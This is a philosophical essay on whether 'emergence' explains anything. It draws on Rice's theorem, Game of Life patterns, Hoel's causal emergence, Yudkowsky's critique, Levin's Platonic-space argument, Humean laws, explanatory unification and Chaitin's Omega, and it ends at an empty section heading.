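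Even the modest version of the finding matters for frog cells. Whether a patch of skin will swim is a far less detailed question than where every molecule in it will be, so the swimming may still be reducible even if the molecules' movements are irreducible.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out the most ambitious version of a general method for finding out what a system will do from its rules without running it. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs, as opposed to how long it takes or how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine in a finite time, for every program, whether the program has the property.

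The proof depends on Alan Turing's earlier discovery that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. If there were such a procedure, we could write a program that reads the text of any program, uses the procedure to check whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, our program would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is impossible.

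Suppose we had a procedure for detecting a property $Q$, such as doubling every number. Assume that a program that runs forever on every input lacks $Q$; if it has $Q$, we can apply the same argument to the absence of $Q$. Let $g$ be a program that has $Q$. To find out whether a program $p$ stops on an input $x$, we write a new program that first runs $p$ on $x$, discards the result, and then runs $g$ on its own input. If $p$ stops on $x$, the new program computes the same thing as $g$, so it has $Q$. If $p$ never stops, the new program runs forever on every input, so it lacks $Q$. We could therefore use the procedure to determine whether $p$ stops on $x$, but Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every program.

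No sound formal theory can prove, for every program that runs for ever, that it never stops. If one could, *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) explains, we could find out whether any program stops by running it while searching through the theory's proofs. But no algorithm can do this for every program.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs, such as a proof that a sorting algorithm always puts its list in order, and results about restricted classes. In Life, streams of gliders can carry signals, and Conway proved that patterns can form a universal computer. As Bedau notes, it follows that no algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. Yet Conway's speed limits hold for infinitely many patterns. Myreen and Carneiro designed a pattern in Life that computes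 Life, using a block of 3,150 by 3,150 cells to represent each cell, and proved that it works, with a computer checking the proof. They used simulation to establish what each kind of logic gate does, and theorems about joining gates then allowed them to ignore what goes on inside.

Rice's theorem also assumes that programs have unlimited time and memory. On a finite grid, we can always find out whether a pattern settles down, because some state must eventually repeat, though this could take a very long time. So the theorem can't show that the behavior of a particular ball of frog cells is impossible to predict.

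### Explaining by the whole

Levin remarks in the same conversation that the idea of a glider is useful, because someone who believed only in individual cells would never build a computer out of gliders. Bedau argues that descriptions of the whole can also give better explanations. Two patterns in Life might each send out six evenly spaced gliders, one because it contains a *glider gun*, which emits gliders at regular intervals for ever, and the other because it is a mess of debris that happens to emit six. In both cases the histories of the individual cells account for the gliders. Those histories are a complete explanation for the debris, but for the gun they leave out the important fact that the same stream would have appeared if something had destroyed the first six gliders, or if a differently built gun of the same kind had been there instead. Bedau compares this to a transit strike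 that makes everyone late for work. One could trace how each car came to block the next, but there was so much traffic that everyone would have been late whichever cars were on the road.

Bedau (2008), in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, holds that patterns like the gun are part of the causal structure of the world whether or not anybody notices them, and not just a convenience for people who can't keep track of every cell. This seems right about the gun, which differs from the debris in what would happen if things went differently. By Woodward's standard, citing the gun is the better explanation. But whatever we learn from it about those other cases also follows from the rules of Life. Someone who had worked out all those cases cell by cell would know that the stream continues, though they might not have noticed what the cases have in common.

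The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to measure how much a description of the whole can add. His measure is *effective information*. Put a system into each of its $n$ states with equal probability, let it take one step, and ask how much the starting state tells us, on average, about the state that follows. If $p_i$ gives the probabilities of the next states after state $i$, and $\bar p$ is the average of all the $p_i$, then

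$$EI = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i)$$

where $H(p) = -\sum p \log_2 p$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The formula takes the uncertainty about the next state for someone who doesn't know the starting state, and subtracts the average uncertainty that remains for someone who does.

Suppose a system has four states. From any of the first three, it moves to one of those three at random, and it never leaves the fourth. If all four starting states are equally likely, so are all four next states, and $H(\bar p)$ is 2 bits. Someone who knows the starting state still faces $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits of uncertainty in three cases out of four and none in the other, which averages 1.189 bits. The effective information is $2 - 1.189 \approx 0.81$ bits. Call the first three states A and the fourth B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. With A and B equally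 likely, the effective information is 1 bit. The less detailed description has more effective information, which Hoel calls *causal emergence*. He concludes that even the most detailed description of some systems can't fully capture their causal structure.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, calls this a matter of normalization. If the four states are equally likely, A is three times as likely as B, and with those probabilities the two-state description also gives 0.81 bits. If instead the fourth state has a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6, the four-state description gives 1 bit. When the probabilities match, the detailed description can never give fewer bits, because the exact state determines the group. Aaronson agrees that there are higher-level causes, such as an itch that makes someone scratch their nose, but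 he doesn't see them as a problem for reductionists.

Hoel had anticipated the objection in the paper Aaronson was criticising, *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory*. He argued that although the experimenter chooses how often to put the system into each state, the choice reveals a causal structure that is already there. Natural influences on a system, he added, may also come in proportions that suit the higher-level description. He also compared a system to a communication channel. Claude Shannon defined a channel's capacity by the best proportions in which to use its inputs, which need not be equal. Hoel later sent Aaronson a response, which did not change Aaronson's mind. In 2025 Hoel published a revised theory, *Causal Emergence 2.0*, which divides a system's causal workings among its levels of description.

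The comparison with a channel helps Hoel's case for the original measure less than it may seem to. The four-state system has a capacity of 1 bit however anyone describes it, and the probabilities 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2 reach that capacity without any grouping. Grouping the states does make it obvious which differences between them affect what happens next, so an experimenter can ignore the others.

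## The objection that emergence names a fact without explaining it

Someone who has worked out how the glider moves has explained its movement, whether or not they call it emergent. But people often use the word without having worked anything out. The computer designer Danny Hillis (1988) made this complaint about artificial intelligence. He thought the idea that intelligence is emergent was popular in large part because it was inscrutable, which let people believe that thought has physical causes while denying that anyone could explain it by them. Our ignorance of how the parts produce the whole, he wrote, offers "a reassuring fog in which to hide the soul".

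### Yudkowsky's substitution test

The best-known version of this objection is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Futility of Emergence* (2007). Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, objects to "emergence" as an explanation in its own right. He accepts the phrase "emerges from" when a specific model follows, as when someone says that chemistry arises from interactions between atoms and quantum electrodynamics describes those interactions in detail. But nobody would feel they understood chemistry better after hearing it called an "arising phenomenon". He adds that the usual definition of emergence, taken literally, fits everything larger than a quark, so hearing that a market crash is emergent tells us little more than that it isn't a quark.

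He suggests two exercises. One is to delete "emergent" from a sentence and see whether the meaning changes. The other is to replace it with "magical" and see whether we know any less about how the thing behaves. His example is "Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing". Deleting the adjective still leaves the claim that intelligence is a product of neurons firing. Neither "emergent" nor "magical" lets us predict what people will find easy or difficult.

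Deleting "emergent" also makes no difference to a sentence that names a mechanism, such as "The frog cells' swimming is an emergent result of cilia beating together and pushing water past the ball." The test therefore can't separate a good explanation from a bad one unless we also compare how much each sentence implies without the word. The frog sentence still implies that the ball will stop if somebody stops the cilia, and that it will turn if the cilia beat harder on one side. The sentence about neurons implies much less, perhaps only that damage to neurons should affect intelligence. If someone says only that intelligence is emergent, deleting the word leaves no claim at all. The test is a good way to find out whether a speaker has an explanation apart from the word, but it doesn't show that the word is useless, since a word can be useful without explaining anything.

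### What the word rules out

In *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* (2017), the blogger DragonGod compares "emergent" to "recursive". A recursive algorithm solves a problem by applying itself to smaller versions of the same problem. Someone who learns that the sorting method quicksort is recursive can't yet write the program, but they have far fewer programs to consider. Being told that quicksort is magical wouldn't narrow the possibilities. DragonGod calls a property of a whole emergent if it arises from the interaction of parts that don't have it to any degree. On this definition, anyone who says that human consciousness is emergent predicts that single neurons aren't conscious. A hive mind whose members were all conscious would not have emergent consciousness.

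A commenter called gjm replied that this definition is usable but covers too much. It makes weighing more than a kilogram an emergent property of a brain, because no neuron weighs that much. Calling consciousness emergent in this sense, gjm says, tells us only that the brain is conscious and its neurons aren't, which we already knew. Other definitions try to exclude dull cases like the brain's weight by requiring "radical novelty" or a property of a "different kind", but gjm finds these phrases about as unclear as the word they are meant to define. The physicist Sean Carroll shares this frustration. He explains in Preposterous Universe's *Emergence and Layers of Reality* that he and Achyuth Parola wanted to define emergence without words like "novelty" and "surprise", and first called their paper "Emergence Without Judgments".

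Another commenter defended the word "emergence" with an example from building computers. Only the assembled machine can run Microsoft Windows, so a better processor won't help if it doesn't fit the socket. This is good advice, but as gjm pointed out, it depends on knowing that the components have to interact, which one can say without mentioning emergence.

Other defenders say that calling something emergent rules out some kinds of explanation. When Yudkowsky's essay first appeared, one reader took "life is emergent" to mean that we don't need an intelligent designer to explain life. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) draws a similar contrast when it describes the functions of a calculator as engineered rather than emergent. Someone who hears that an ant colony's behaviour is emergent in this sense can rule out an ant that gives the orders, but still doesn't know which of the remaining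 explanations is right. Levin also denies that anyone designed the xenobot's swimming, so he could himself call it emergent in this sense.

James Stephen Brown (2025), in *Emergence Spirals*, agrees with Yudkowsky that people overuse the word "emergence", and tries to say what it excludes. For Brown, the noise and heat of traffic are not emergent, but an efficient transport network is. Slime moulds searching for food build networks that closely resemble Tokyo's railways, though the two are made of different things. Eyes have evolved independently in more than twenty species, and we call them all eyes because they do the same job. Brown concludes that calling something emergent fits it to a structure we already recognise, but doesn't explain what it is. This can be useful, since whatever makes a network efficient may help to explain both the railways and the slime moulds, but the explanation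 would still have to come from an account of efficient networks. One of Brown's readers objected that he had invented a new concept and given it the old name, which leaves the criticism of the old concept unanswered.

A comment on *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* quotes a similar complaint that Yudkowsky made in 2009. He wrote that people kept telling him emergence had a useful meaning, but the meaning was different every time. The programmer Eric Raymond, for instance, took it to mean that no account of intelligence could use only neurons and groups of neurons as its units. Raymond's claim is much bolder than DragonGod's. Yudkowsky advised people to say what they mean without the word, as if they were two theologians who had to hold a discussion without saying "God".

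This is good advice, because the same word can cover both a modest claim and a bold one. A comment on *The Reality of Emergence* gives the example of systems of a hundred billion neurons. The modest claim is that at least one such system is conscious. The bold claim is that most of them are, so simulating enough randomly connected neurons will produce consciousness. Human brains are excellent evidence for the modest claim but provide almost no support for the bold one. The replies show that Yudkowsky went too far in suggesting that "emergent" never conveys more than "magical", although each reply also supplies a plainer sentence that conveys the same information.

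### Levin's charge

Yudkowsky wants people to replace the word "emergence" with a model. Levin complains that people who use it have stopped looking for order among the things they find. In his Thoughtforms Life Podcast conversation with the philosopher David Resnik, he asks why some gene regulatory networks, which are sets of genes that switch one another on and off, have a memory. He says the emergentist answers "They just do", which he finds "defeatist and anti-science". In *Ingressing Minds* he contrasts merely cataloguing such facts with a "non-mysterian" approach that discovers them systematically. In philosophy, a mysterian thinks a problem lies beyond human understanding.

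We can set out his argument like this:

1. Some bodies and programs have competences that nobody designed and that no history of selection favoured.
2. To call such a competence emergent is only to say that it is a regularity that holds in our world.
3. Saying that a regularity holds doesn't explain it or help anyone find the next one.
4. These regularities are either a random collection of facts or parts of an ordered, non-physical space.
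5. Scientists do better to assume that there is order, because they can then investigate it systematically.
6. Scientists should therefore assume that there is such a space.

Levin describes emergentists as "very minimal physicalists" who want no extra spaces. He says he can't disprove their position or prove his own, but he thinks his is more useful.

The xenobots are part of the evidence for premise 1, which we can grant for now. Premise 3 is correct, and Yudkowsky would agree with it. Premise 5 is sensible advice. Premises 2 and 4 are weak.

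Premise 2 is unfair as a description of what researchers do. Conway's speed limits and Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse-grained descriptions both came from people looking for order in what simple rules produce. The charge better fits Samuel Alexander's "natural piety" and people who comment only after the event. Levin says in the Thoughtforms Life Podcast that once an experiment has worked, someone can always say it was just chemistry doing what chemistry does. He wants a view that leads people to experiments they wouldn't otherwise have tried.

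That is a good standard, but it applies to his own view too. A biologist who says a form comes from a Platonic space but can't say which forms to expect next has done no better than someone who calls it emergent. In the blog post *Michael Levin's Platonic Space Argument* (2025), a writer whose field is economics asks whether appealing to such a space explains anything or merely restates the impression that mathematics comes first.

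### Not yet explained, no short explanation, no explanation

Someone who says "they just do" may mean that nobody has explained the fact yet, in which case more biological research is needed. Much about the xenobot is still unexplained.

Or the speaker may mean that the fact has no short explanation. One example may be that the R pentomino takes 1,103 steps to settle down. Every step follows from the rules and the starting pattern, so the number has a complete explanation and isn't a brute fact, but there may be no explanation shorter than working through all the steps.

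An ordered space of patterns couldn't supply a shorter explanation either. If a map of the space let someone work out the number 1,103 from a few general principles, without running the pattern, the map would be a short cut, and we have assumed that there isn't one. The map could include the number if somebody had already run the pattern and recorded the result, but that part of the map would then be a catalogue, which Levin was trying to avoid. Where understanding one pattern does lead quickly to others, short cuts exist, and people can look for them by studying the rules.

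Finally, the speaker may mean that the fact has no explanation, however long. If Broad was right about smells, the law that connects ammonia's structure to its smell is such a fact. The most basic laws of physics may be too. "It just does" is the correct answer for a brute fact, even if it is disappointing.

These are easy to confuse. In the recent paper *Emergence explains nothing and is bad science*, the philosopher John Heil complains that people mistake gaps in explanation for gaps in reality. A strong emergentist makes this mistake if they call a fact brute only because nobody has derived it. Levin makes a related mistake in reading emergentists, by taking "emergent" to mean "without explanation" even when the speaker means only that the explanation is long or still missing.

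### The same rule in another universe

The phrase "in our world" in premise 2 wrongly suggests that another universe might contain the same gene network without the memory. A very simple network shows why it could not.

Suppose two genes, A and B, are each on at the next step if and only if the other is off now. If A is on and B is off, they stay that way, because A keeps B off and nothing keeps A off. If a chemical signal then holds A off for two steps, both genes are off after the first step, and B is on after the second, because A was off a step earlier. When the signal ends, B keeps A off, so the network stays in this state indefinitely, as a record of the signal.

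If B had no effect on A, and A was on whenever the signal was absent, A would turn back on as soon as the signal ended. B would turn off one step later, and the record of the signal would be lost. The network has a memory because each gene switches off the other. Real genes are more complicated, with many levels of activity between on and off, but even this simplified model is a better answer to Levin's question than "they just do".

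Nothing in this reasoning depends on which universe the genes are in. If a system starts in the state $a$ and changes by the rule $F$ at every step, then

$$x_0 = a \ \text{ and } \ x_{t+1} = F(x_t) \ \text{ for all } t \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x_t = F^t(a)$$

The part before the arrow can be true in one universe and false in another, because whether any cell contains two genes that work like this depends on chemistry and the history of life. But wherever that part is true, the part after the arrow is true as well, and the same would hold for two electrical relays wired to switch each other off. If the rule involves chance, the argument works once we also specify how each chance event turns out.

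Levin himself makes almost the same point in his symposium talk. He says that certain networks can learn because of how they are connected, and that this requires neither evolution nor "any particular fact of physics". The same is true of the two genes' memory. This point is hard to reconcile with the complaint that emergence leaves us with facts that merely hold in our world, because an emergentist who derives the memory from the connections has explained why any network connected that way must have it.

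### Order without a further realm

Premise 4 gives a choice between random facts and an ordered, non-physical space. The two genes suggest a third possibility, that the facts are orderly because they follow mathematically from rules.

Each of the two genes can behave in one of four ways: it is on when the other is on, on when the other is off, always on, or always off. This gives $4 \times 4 = 16$ possible networks. A steady state is one that the network never leaves by itself. A network needs at least two steady states to store a record as one of them, as the network above does.

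| Behaviour of the two genes | Number of networks | Steady states in each |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is always on or always off | 12 | 1 |
| One is on when the other is on, and the other is on when the first is off | 2 | 0 |
| Both are on when the other is on | 1 | 2 |
| Both are on when the other is off | 1 | 2 |

This is because A influences itself through B. If the influence returns reversed, A can't be steady, because being on leads to being off and being off leads to being on. If it returns unchanged, A can stay on or stay off, which gives two steady states. Two reversals cancel out, so two genes that switch each other off have a memory, as do two that switch each other on. If one gene never changes, no influence gets around the loop and there is only one steady state.

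The argument extends to a ring of any number of genes in which each responds only to the one before. If no gene is fixed, the ring has two steady states when the number of reversals is even and none when it is odd. Someone who understands the pair can therefore work out how many steady states a ring of a thousand genes has, even if nobody has built or simulated it. Levin wanted this kind of prediction and thought the catalogue couldn't provide it, but it follows from the rules with a little reasoning. He explains in the Thoughtforms Life Podcast that he uses the word "space" because its contents are related to one another, not because anyone could travel through it. The sixteen networks already form a small space in that sense.

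Resnik suggests a third option in the same conversation. The patterns could be real and exist before any organism that shows them, yet be part of the physical world, because the universe has a mathematical structure. Levin replies with his example of *e*, whose value no physicist could change. He has a point, because no experiment could give the ring a steady state while the genes follow the rule and the number of reversals is odd. The same point counts against *Constraint, Not Ingression* (2026), a blog essay arguing that physical constraint fully explains the phenomena Levin cites. Physical constraints may well explain why real genes follow a particular rule, but not why the rule has the consequences it has.

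The derivation therefore uses facts that physics doesn't settle, but accepting them commits a biologist to rather little. Resnik proposes a version of Platonism which says only that some mathematical facts don't reduce to physical ones, without saying where numbers are or what they are made of. Levin agrees that this is the place to start, but he thinks the space may also contain things that nobody has counted as mathematics, such as patterns that behavioural scientists would be better placed to study. He thinks it would be arbitrary to rule this out in advance. This idea may be worth testing, but the objection to emergence doesn't support it, because someone can find "they just do" unacceptable and still be satisfied by the argument about the ring.

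Some people would not accept even the minimal version. *Michael Levin's Platonic Space Argument* points out that a formalist, who sees mathematics as working out what follows from chosen axioms, would not regard its results as further objects outside the physical world. A structuralist would say that mathematics describes relations that many different systems can share, as the genes and the relays do. These philosophers disagree about what makes a theorem true, but they can all follow the argument about the ring, and all would expect a ring with three reversals never to settle down.

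## When a more general account leaves less unexplained

The argument about the ring assumes that each gene keeps following its rule. If someone asks why a particular gene has just switched off, a biologist might answer that genes of this kind always switch off when the gene before them is on. This answer cites a regularity, but some regularities explain none of their instances. For example, the fact that every member of the Greensbury School Board is bald doesn't explain why any particular member is bald. Philosophers disagree about whether laws of nature explain their instances.

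### Laws as summaries

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that all we observe in nature is one event following another. The first time a man sees one billiard ball strike another and the second ball move, Hume writes, he can't say that the two events are connected, only that they occurred together. After seeing many such collisions, he says they are connected. The later collisions were just like the first, so all that has changed is that he now expects the second ball to move. Hume therefore defined a cause as an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second.

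David Lewis, an American philosopher, developed this idea into a theory of laws, which Loewer (2019) explains and defends in *Humean Laws and Explanation*. Lewis proposed that the world is fundamentally an arrangement of basic properties across space and time, which philosophers call the Humean mosaic. Nothing in it forces one event to follow another. Many true theories describe the mosaic, ranging from simple ones that leave out nearly everything to a full list of events, which is extremely complicated. For Lewis, a regularity is a law if it follows from the theory that best balances simplicity and informativeness. The baldness of a school board's members is not a law, because adding it would make the theory more complicated but hardly more informative.

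This also applies to laws of chance. A list of a million measurements of an electron's spin would be very long. If the results look like coin tosses, we can replace the list with a theory in which each result has a probability of one half and doesn't depend on the others. That theory is short and still fairly informative.

### Whether a summary can explain

David Armstrong (1983) argued that a regularity can't explain its instances. Suppose every patch of frog skin anyone has watched has rounded up, and we try to explain this by saying that all patches round up. If the law is only a regularity, it consists of the fact that the watched patches round up and the fact that the unwatched ones do. So part of the explanation is the thing we wanted to explain. Tim Maudlin later made a similar complaint about Lewis's theory, arguing that if the mosaic makes the laws what they are, the laws can't account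 for features of the mosaic.

In *Two Accounts of Laws and Time*, Loewer replied that the objection confuses two kinds of explanation. A *metaphysical* explanation identifies what a fact consists in. For example, the temperature of a gas consists in the average energy of its molecules. A *scientific* explanation typically cites earlier events and laws, such as when we say that a balloon burst because somebody heated the air inside. Loewer sees no circularity in holding that the mosaic explains the laws metaphysically and the laws explain events in the mosaic scientifically.

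Lange (2012), in *Grounding, scientific explanation, and Humean laws*, answered that the two kinds of explanation are linked. He argued that if a fact helps to explain an event scientifically, so does whatever that fact consists in. For example, an object tips over because its centre of mass isn't above its base. The position of the centre of mass consists in the positions and masses of the object's parts, so these also help to explain why it tips over. Now suppose the law that sodium salts burn yellow helps to explain why a certain flame is yellow. On Lewis's theory, the law holds because of the mosaic, and the colour of this flame is part of the mosaic. By Lange's principle, the flame's being yellow helps to explain itself.

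Loewer accepts the principle for causal explanations like the one about the tipping object, but not for laws, because on Lewis's theory laws describe events and don't cause them. Other defenders of Lewis, including Duguid (2021), say that a law explains an event by fitting it into a pattern that covers many others. Breaking the law into its instances would destroy the pattern, so the instances don't explain what the law explains.

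Lange (2023), in *A new circularity in explanations by Humean laws of nature*, tries to re-establish the circularity using only metaphysical explanation. The yellow flame is one more instance of the regularity, so it helps to make the regularity a law. The regularity can explain the flame because it is a law. The flame therefore helps to give the law its power to explain that flame. A follower of Lewis can accept this and call it harmless, since on Lewis's view the flame doesn't depend on the law. Lange replies that a law hardly counts as explaining the flame if the flame doesn't depend on it.

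I think Lange is right that a summary isn't responsible for what it summarises, but it is unclear whether the alternative does better. Many of Lewis's critics hold that laws exist over and above events and govern what happens. Loewer asks how they do this. A law has no location and is not an event, so it can't be a cause in the ordinary sense. If we simply assume a further thing that guarantees each fundamental regularity, we have as many unexplained items as before. John Foster objects that without such a thing, it would be an astonishing coincidence that gravity has always worked the same way. Loewer answers that calling it a coincidence assumes the world came about by something like a series of coin tosses, and that it would be just as astonishing for the world to have orderly governing laws.

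We don't have to settle this for the frog cells. Lange's argument is about single events, such as the colour of one flame. He accepts that unification has a role in explaining regularities, though he points out that in the most famous cases scientists also discovered more basic facts responsible for the ones they unified. The way loose frog skin rounds up and swims is a regularity, and hardly anyone would call it a fundamental one.

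### Fewer facts to accept

Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, claimed that science increases our understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept as given. His main example was the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules. The laws of mechanics, applied to these molecules, let us derive the law relating a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. Friedman says this derivation alone would only replace one brute fact with another. But the same laws also yield the rate at which gases diffuse and, within limits, the heat needed to warm them, so one assumption about molecules replaces three separate facts about gases.

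Newton's theory shows how this works in more detail. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between bodies of mass $M$ and $m$ at a distance $r$ as $GMm/r^2$, where $G$ is a constant. By his second law of motion, a body's acceleration is the force on it divided by its mass. The body of mass $m$ therefore accelerates towards the other at

$$a = \frac{GM}{r^2}$$

whatever its own mass.

For a stone near the ground, $M$ is the mass of the Earth and $r$ is the stone's distance from the Earth's centre. That distance barely changes during a fall of a few metres, so the acceleration is nearly constant, and Galileo's law $v = gt$ follows.

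For a planet, $M$ is the mass of the Sun. A body that goes round a circle of radius $r$ in a time $T$ accelerates towards the centre at $4\pi^2 r/T^2$. If gravity supplies this acceleration, then

$$T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2}{GM}\,r^3$$

This is Kepler's third law, for circular orbits. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last $5.2^{3/2} \approx 11.9$ Earth years, which matches observation. Kepler's other two laws take more work to derive. The line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times because the force always points towards the Sun, and the orbits are ellipses because the force weakens with the square of the distance.

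The tides come from differences in the Moon's pull. Let $M$ now be the mass of the Moon, $d$ its distance from the centre of the Earth, and $R$ the radius of the Earth. The water facing the Moon is closer to it than the Earth's centre is, so the Moon accelerates that water more, by

$$\frac{GM}{(d-R)^2} - \frac{GM}{d^2} \approx \frac{2GMR}{d^3}$$

The Moon accelerates the water on the near side of the Earth more than it accelerates the Earth's centre, and the water on the far side less, by about the same amount. The sea therefore tends to bulge on both sides, and as the Earth turns, most coasts have two high tides a day. The formula also applies to the Sun, which pulls on the Earth nearly 180 times as strongly as the Moon does. But the difference in pull across the Earth falls off with the cube of the distance, and the Sun is about 390 times as far away, so it raises tides less than half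 as high. At new and full moon the two effects add up, so the highest tides come about every two weeks.

Newton's theory of gravity reduces the number of laws we have to accept, because a single law applies to planets, falling stones and tides, which don't seem related. But it leaves some facts unexplained. We still have to find out the masses and distances by observation, and to predict the height of the tide in a particular harbour, we also need to know the shape of the coast.

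### What to count

The number of laws an account leaves unexplained depends on how we count them. Kepler's three laws, Galileo's law, the two daily tides and the fortnightly high tides make six regularities. Newton explained them with four laws, three of motion and one of gravitation. We could join his four laws with "and" and call them one, but we could do the same with the original six and also reduce them to one, without using Newton's theory.

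Friedman saw this problem and answered that a statement counts as several if we can divide it into parts that we could have good grounds to accept without having good grounds to accept the whole. The long sentence about planets, stones and tides divides in this way, because observations of Mars can support Kepler's laws without supporting any claim about tides.

Philip Kitcher showed in 1976 that this definition has counterexamples, as Gemes (1994), in *Explanation, Unification, & Content*, acknowledges while trying to repair it. The definition requires one separately supported law to yield the result by itself, but many explanations need several laws together. Experiments with colliding balls support Newton's laws of motion but not his law of gravitation, so by Friedman's standard these are separate laws, yet deriving the tides requires both. The definition therefore seems to exclude the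 kind of explanation it was meant to describe.

Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, suggests judging explanations by counting the patterns of argument they use. A pattern is an argument with blanks, together with instructions for filling them and an account of which steps follow from which. In one Newtonian pattern, we divide the force on a body by its mass to get its acceleration, then work out where the body will go. The body can be Mars, a stone or a cubic metre of seawater. The best set of explanations uses the fewest patterns to reach the most conclusions. Anyone who accepts a pattern must accept it wherever it applies, so a person who uses this one to explain the path of Mars can't refuse to use it for Venus.

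Without Kitcher's requirement that patterns be stringent, we could reduce their number just by loosening their instructions. With loose enough instructions, a single pattern would fit every argument, but it wouldn't unify them. Instructions so strict that each argument needs its own pattern wouldn't unify them either. Kitcher doesn't give a general rule for weighing stringency against the number of patterns and conclusions, but he thinks we can still compare real scientific theories.

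Unification isn't enough for an explanation. In *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry*, Barnes argues that Kitcher's theory can't account for why explanation runs in only one direction, so it faces a problem like the flagpole problem for Hempel's. Kitcher thinks our ideas about what causes what come from the best-unified set of explanations, not the other way round. Barnes seems right to me about the definition of explanation. But if two accounts both start from things the outcome depends on, the one that needs fewer assumptions still has an advantage.

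### A test for general accounts

Friedman and Kitcher suggest a test for any general account of the patterns found in living things and machines. The account must let us derive the particular facts from fewer assumptions than we would need if we listed each one separately.

We can state a rough version in bits. Write the facts as a string $D$ of 0s and 1s, and let $L(D)$ be its length. Let $L(A)$ be the number of bits it takes to state the account, and $L(D \mid A)$ the number it takes to specify the facts for someone who already has the account. The account leaves less unexplained only if

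$$L(A) + L(D \mid A) < L(D)$$

There are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ rings of twenty genes in which each gene either copies or reverses the one before, so a table recording whether each ring has a steady state contains more than a million bits. A ring has a steady state if and only if its number of reversals is even, and this one-sentence rule is enough to fill in the whole table.

Someone could instead say that a ring has a steady state because it takes part in a pattern of steadiness. If we can tell which rings take part only by checking which have a steady state, we still need all the original entries, and this account adds only a new word to each.

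A bare list of all possible patterns also fails. Suppose biologists plan to cut out twenty patches of frog skin and record a 1 for each patch that swims and a 0 for each that doesn't. There are again 1,048,576 possible records. A very short computer program can print them all, and the true record must be among them. But identifying it takes 20 bits, the length of the record itself, so the list saves nothing.

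The list is compatible with every result of the experiment, so the biologists can't use it to predict what will happen. Lewis measured how informative a statement is by the possibilities it excludes, and this list excludes none. The list resembles Kitcher's loosest pattern, which fits every argument.

To improve on a bare list of outcomes, an account has to exclude some outcomes or make some likelier than others. If it gives an outcome the probability $p$, a well-chosen code can specify it in about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. When all the records are equally likely, each one takes 20 bits. If the account gives a probability of 1/4 to the record in which every patch swims, that record takes only 2 bits, although many others will then need more than 20. Simplicity bias may improve on a list in this way, if it makes simple outcomes likelier. Levin doesn't intend a bare list, since he wants his space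 of patterns to be ordered, but the order has to exclude some outcomes or make some likelier before it can improve on one.

### Truths that nobody can shorten

Sometimes no account can pass the test, even in mathematics. *Omega and why maths has no TOEs* (Chaitin, 2005) contrasts the old hope of deriving every mathematical truth from a finite set of axioms with Gödel's discovery that this is impossible. Chaitin added a measure of how much information the axioms would need.

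Choose a programming language that writes programs in 0s and 1s, in which no complete program is the beginning of another. Now toss a coin for each digit until the digits form a complete program, and run it. Chaitin's number $\Omega$ is the probability that this produces a program that eventually stops:

$$\Omega = \sum_{p\ \text{stops}} 2^{-|p|}$$

where $|p|$ is the number of bits in the program $p$. If the only programs that stopped were 0 and 110, for example, $\Omega$ would be $1/2 + 1/8$, or 0.101 in binary.

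Anyone who knew the first $n$ binary digits of $\Omega$ could find out which programs of up to $n$ bits stop. They would run all programs in turn, a few steps at a time, and add $2^{-|p|}$ to a total whenever a program $p$ stopped. Eventually the total would reach the number that the known digits represent. After that, no other program of up to $n$ bits could stop, because it would add at least $2^{-n}$ to the total, and less than $2^{-n}$ of $\Omega$ would remain.

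If a program much shorter than $n$ bits could print those $n$ digits, we could add a fixed number of instructions that use the digits to find every program of up to $n$ bits that stops, collect their outputs, and print something not among them. If the original program were short enough, the extended one would also have no more than $n$ bits, so its output would have to be among those it had collected. This is a contradiction, so any program that prints the first $n$ digits must have at least about $n$ bits.

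The same limit applies to axioms. A program can search through everything that follows from a set of axioms, so if the axioms are true and take $N$ bits to state, they can't determine many more than $N$ digits of $\Omega$. To derive another thousand digits, we would need about a thousand more bits of axioms, so we might as well assume the digits themselves. Chaitin (2006) discusses this irreducible complexity of pure mathematics in *The Halting Probability Omega*.

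Given enough time, anyone can work out the R pentomino's 1,103 steps from the rules of Life. Even unlimited time isn't enough to work out $\Omega$, because someone who keeps running programs and adding to the total has no general way to tell which digits have reached their final values.

Chaitin concludes that the digits of $\Omega$ are "true for no reason". In a passage quoted in *Incompressibility and Incompleteness*, he says that in pure mathematics the reason something is true is called a proof. Crowell (2006), in *interpretation of Chaitin's work*, a mailing-list discussion among logicians and others, notes that Chaitin's own book describes his interpretation as controversial. A reply in the same discussion points out that every such fact has a proof in some system of axioms. This is true, but the system could include the fact itself as an axiom, and the proof would then explain nothing.

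Koskensilta makes a better objection in *interpretation of Chaitin's work*. When we say something is true for no reason, we usually mean that there is no reason, not just that we can't give one. Chaitin's result doesn't show that there is no reason. Each digit of $\Omega$ has the value it does because certain programs stop and others don't. A program that stops does so after a definite series of steps, and one that runs forever does so because every step leads to another, even if no proof from the axioms we accept covers all the steps at once. If an explanation has to be finite and start from something simpler than the result, then long stretches of $\Omega$ have none. But they aren't brute facts in the way Broad thought the smell of ammonia was, because they follow from the definition of $\Omega$ and what each program does.

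Chaitin's result also doesn't show that any particular ability of a cell or a machine is like this. The rule about reversals covers rings of every length, and it is as much a part of mathematics as $\Omega$ is. A realm of all mathematical truths would contain both, so even if an ability belonged to such a realm, we would still have to find out whether any general rule covered it.

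## Mathematical facts as explanations of physical ones

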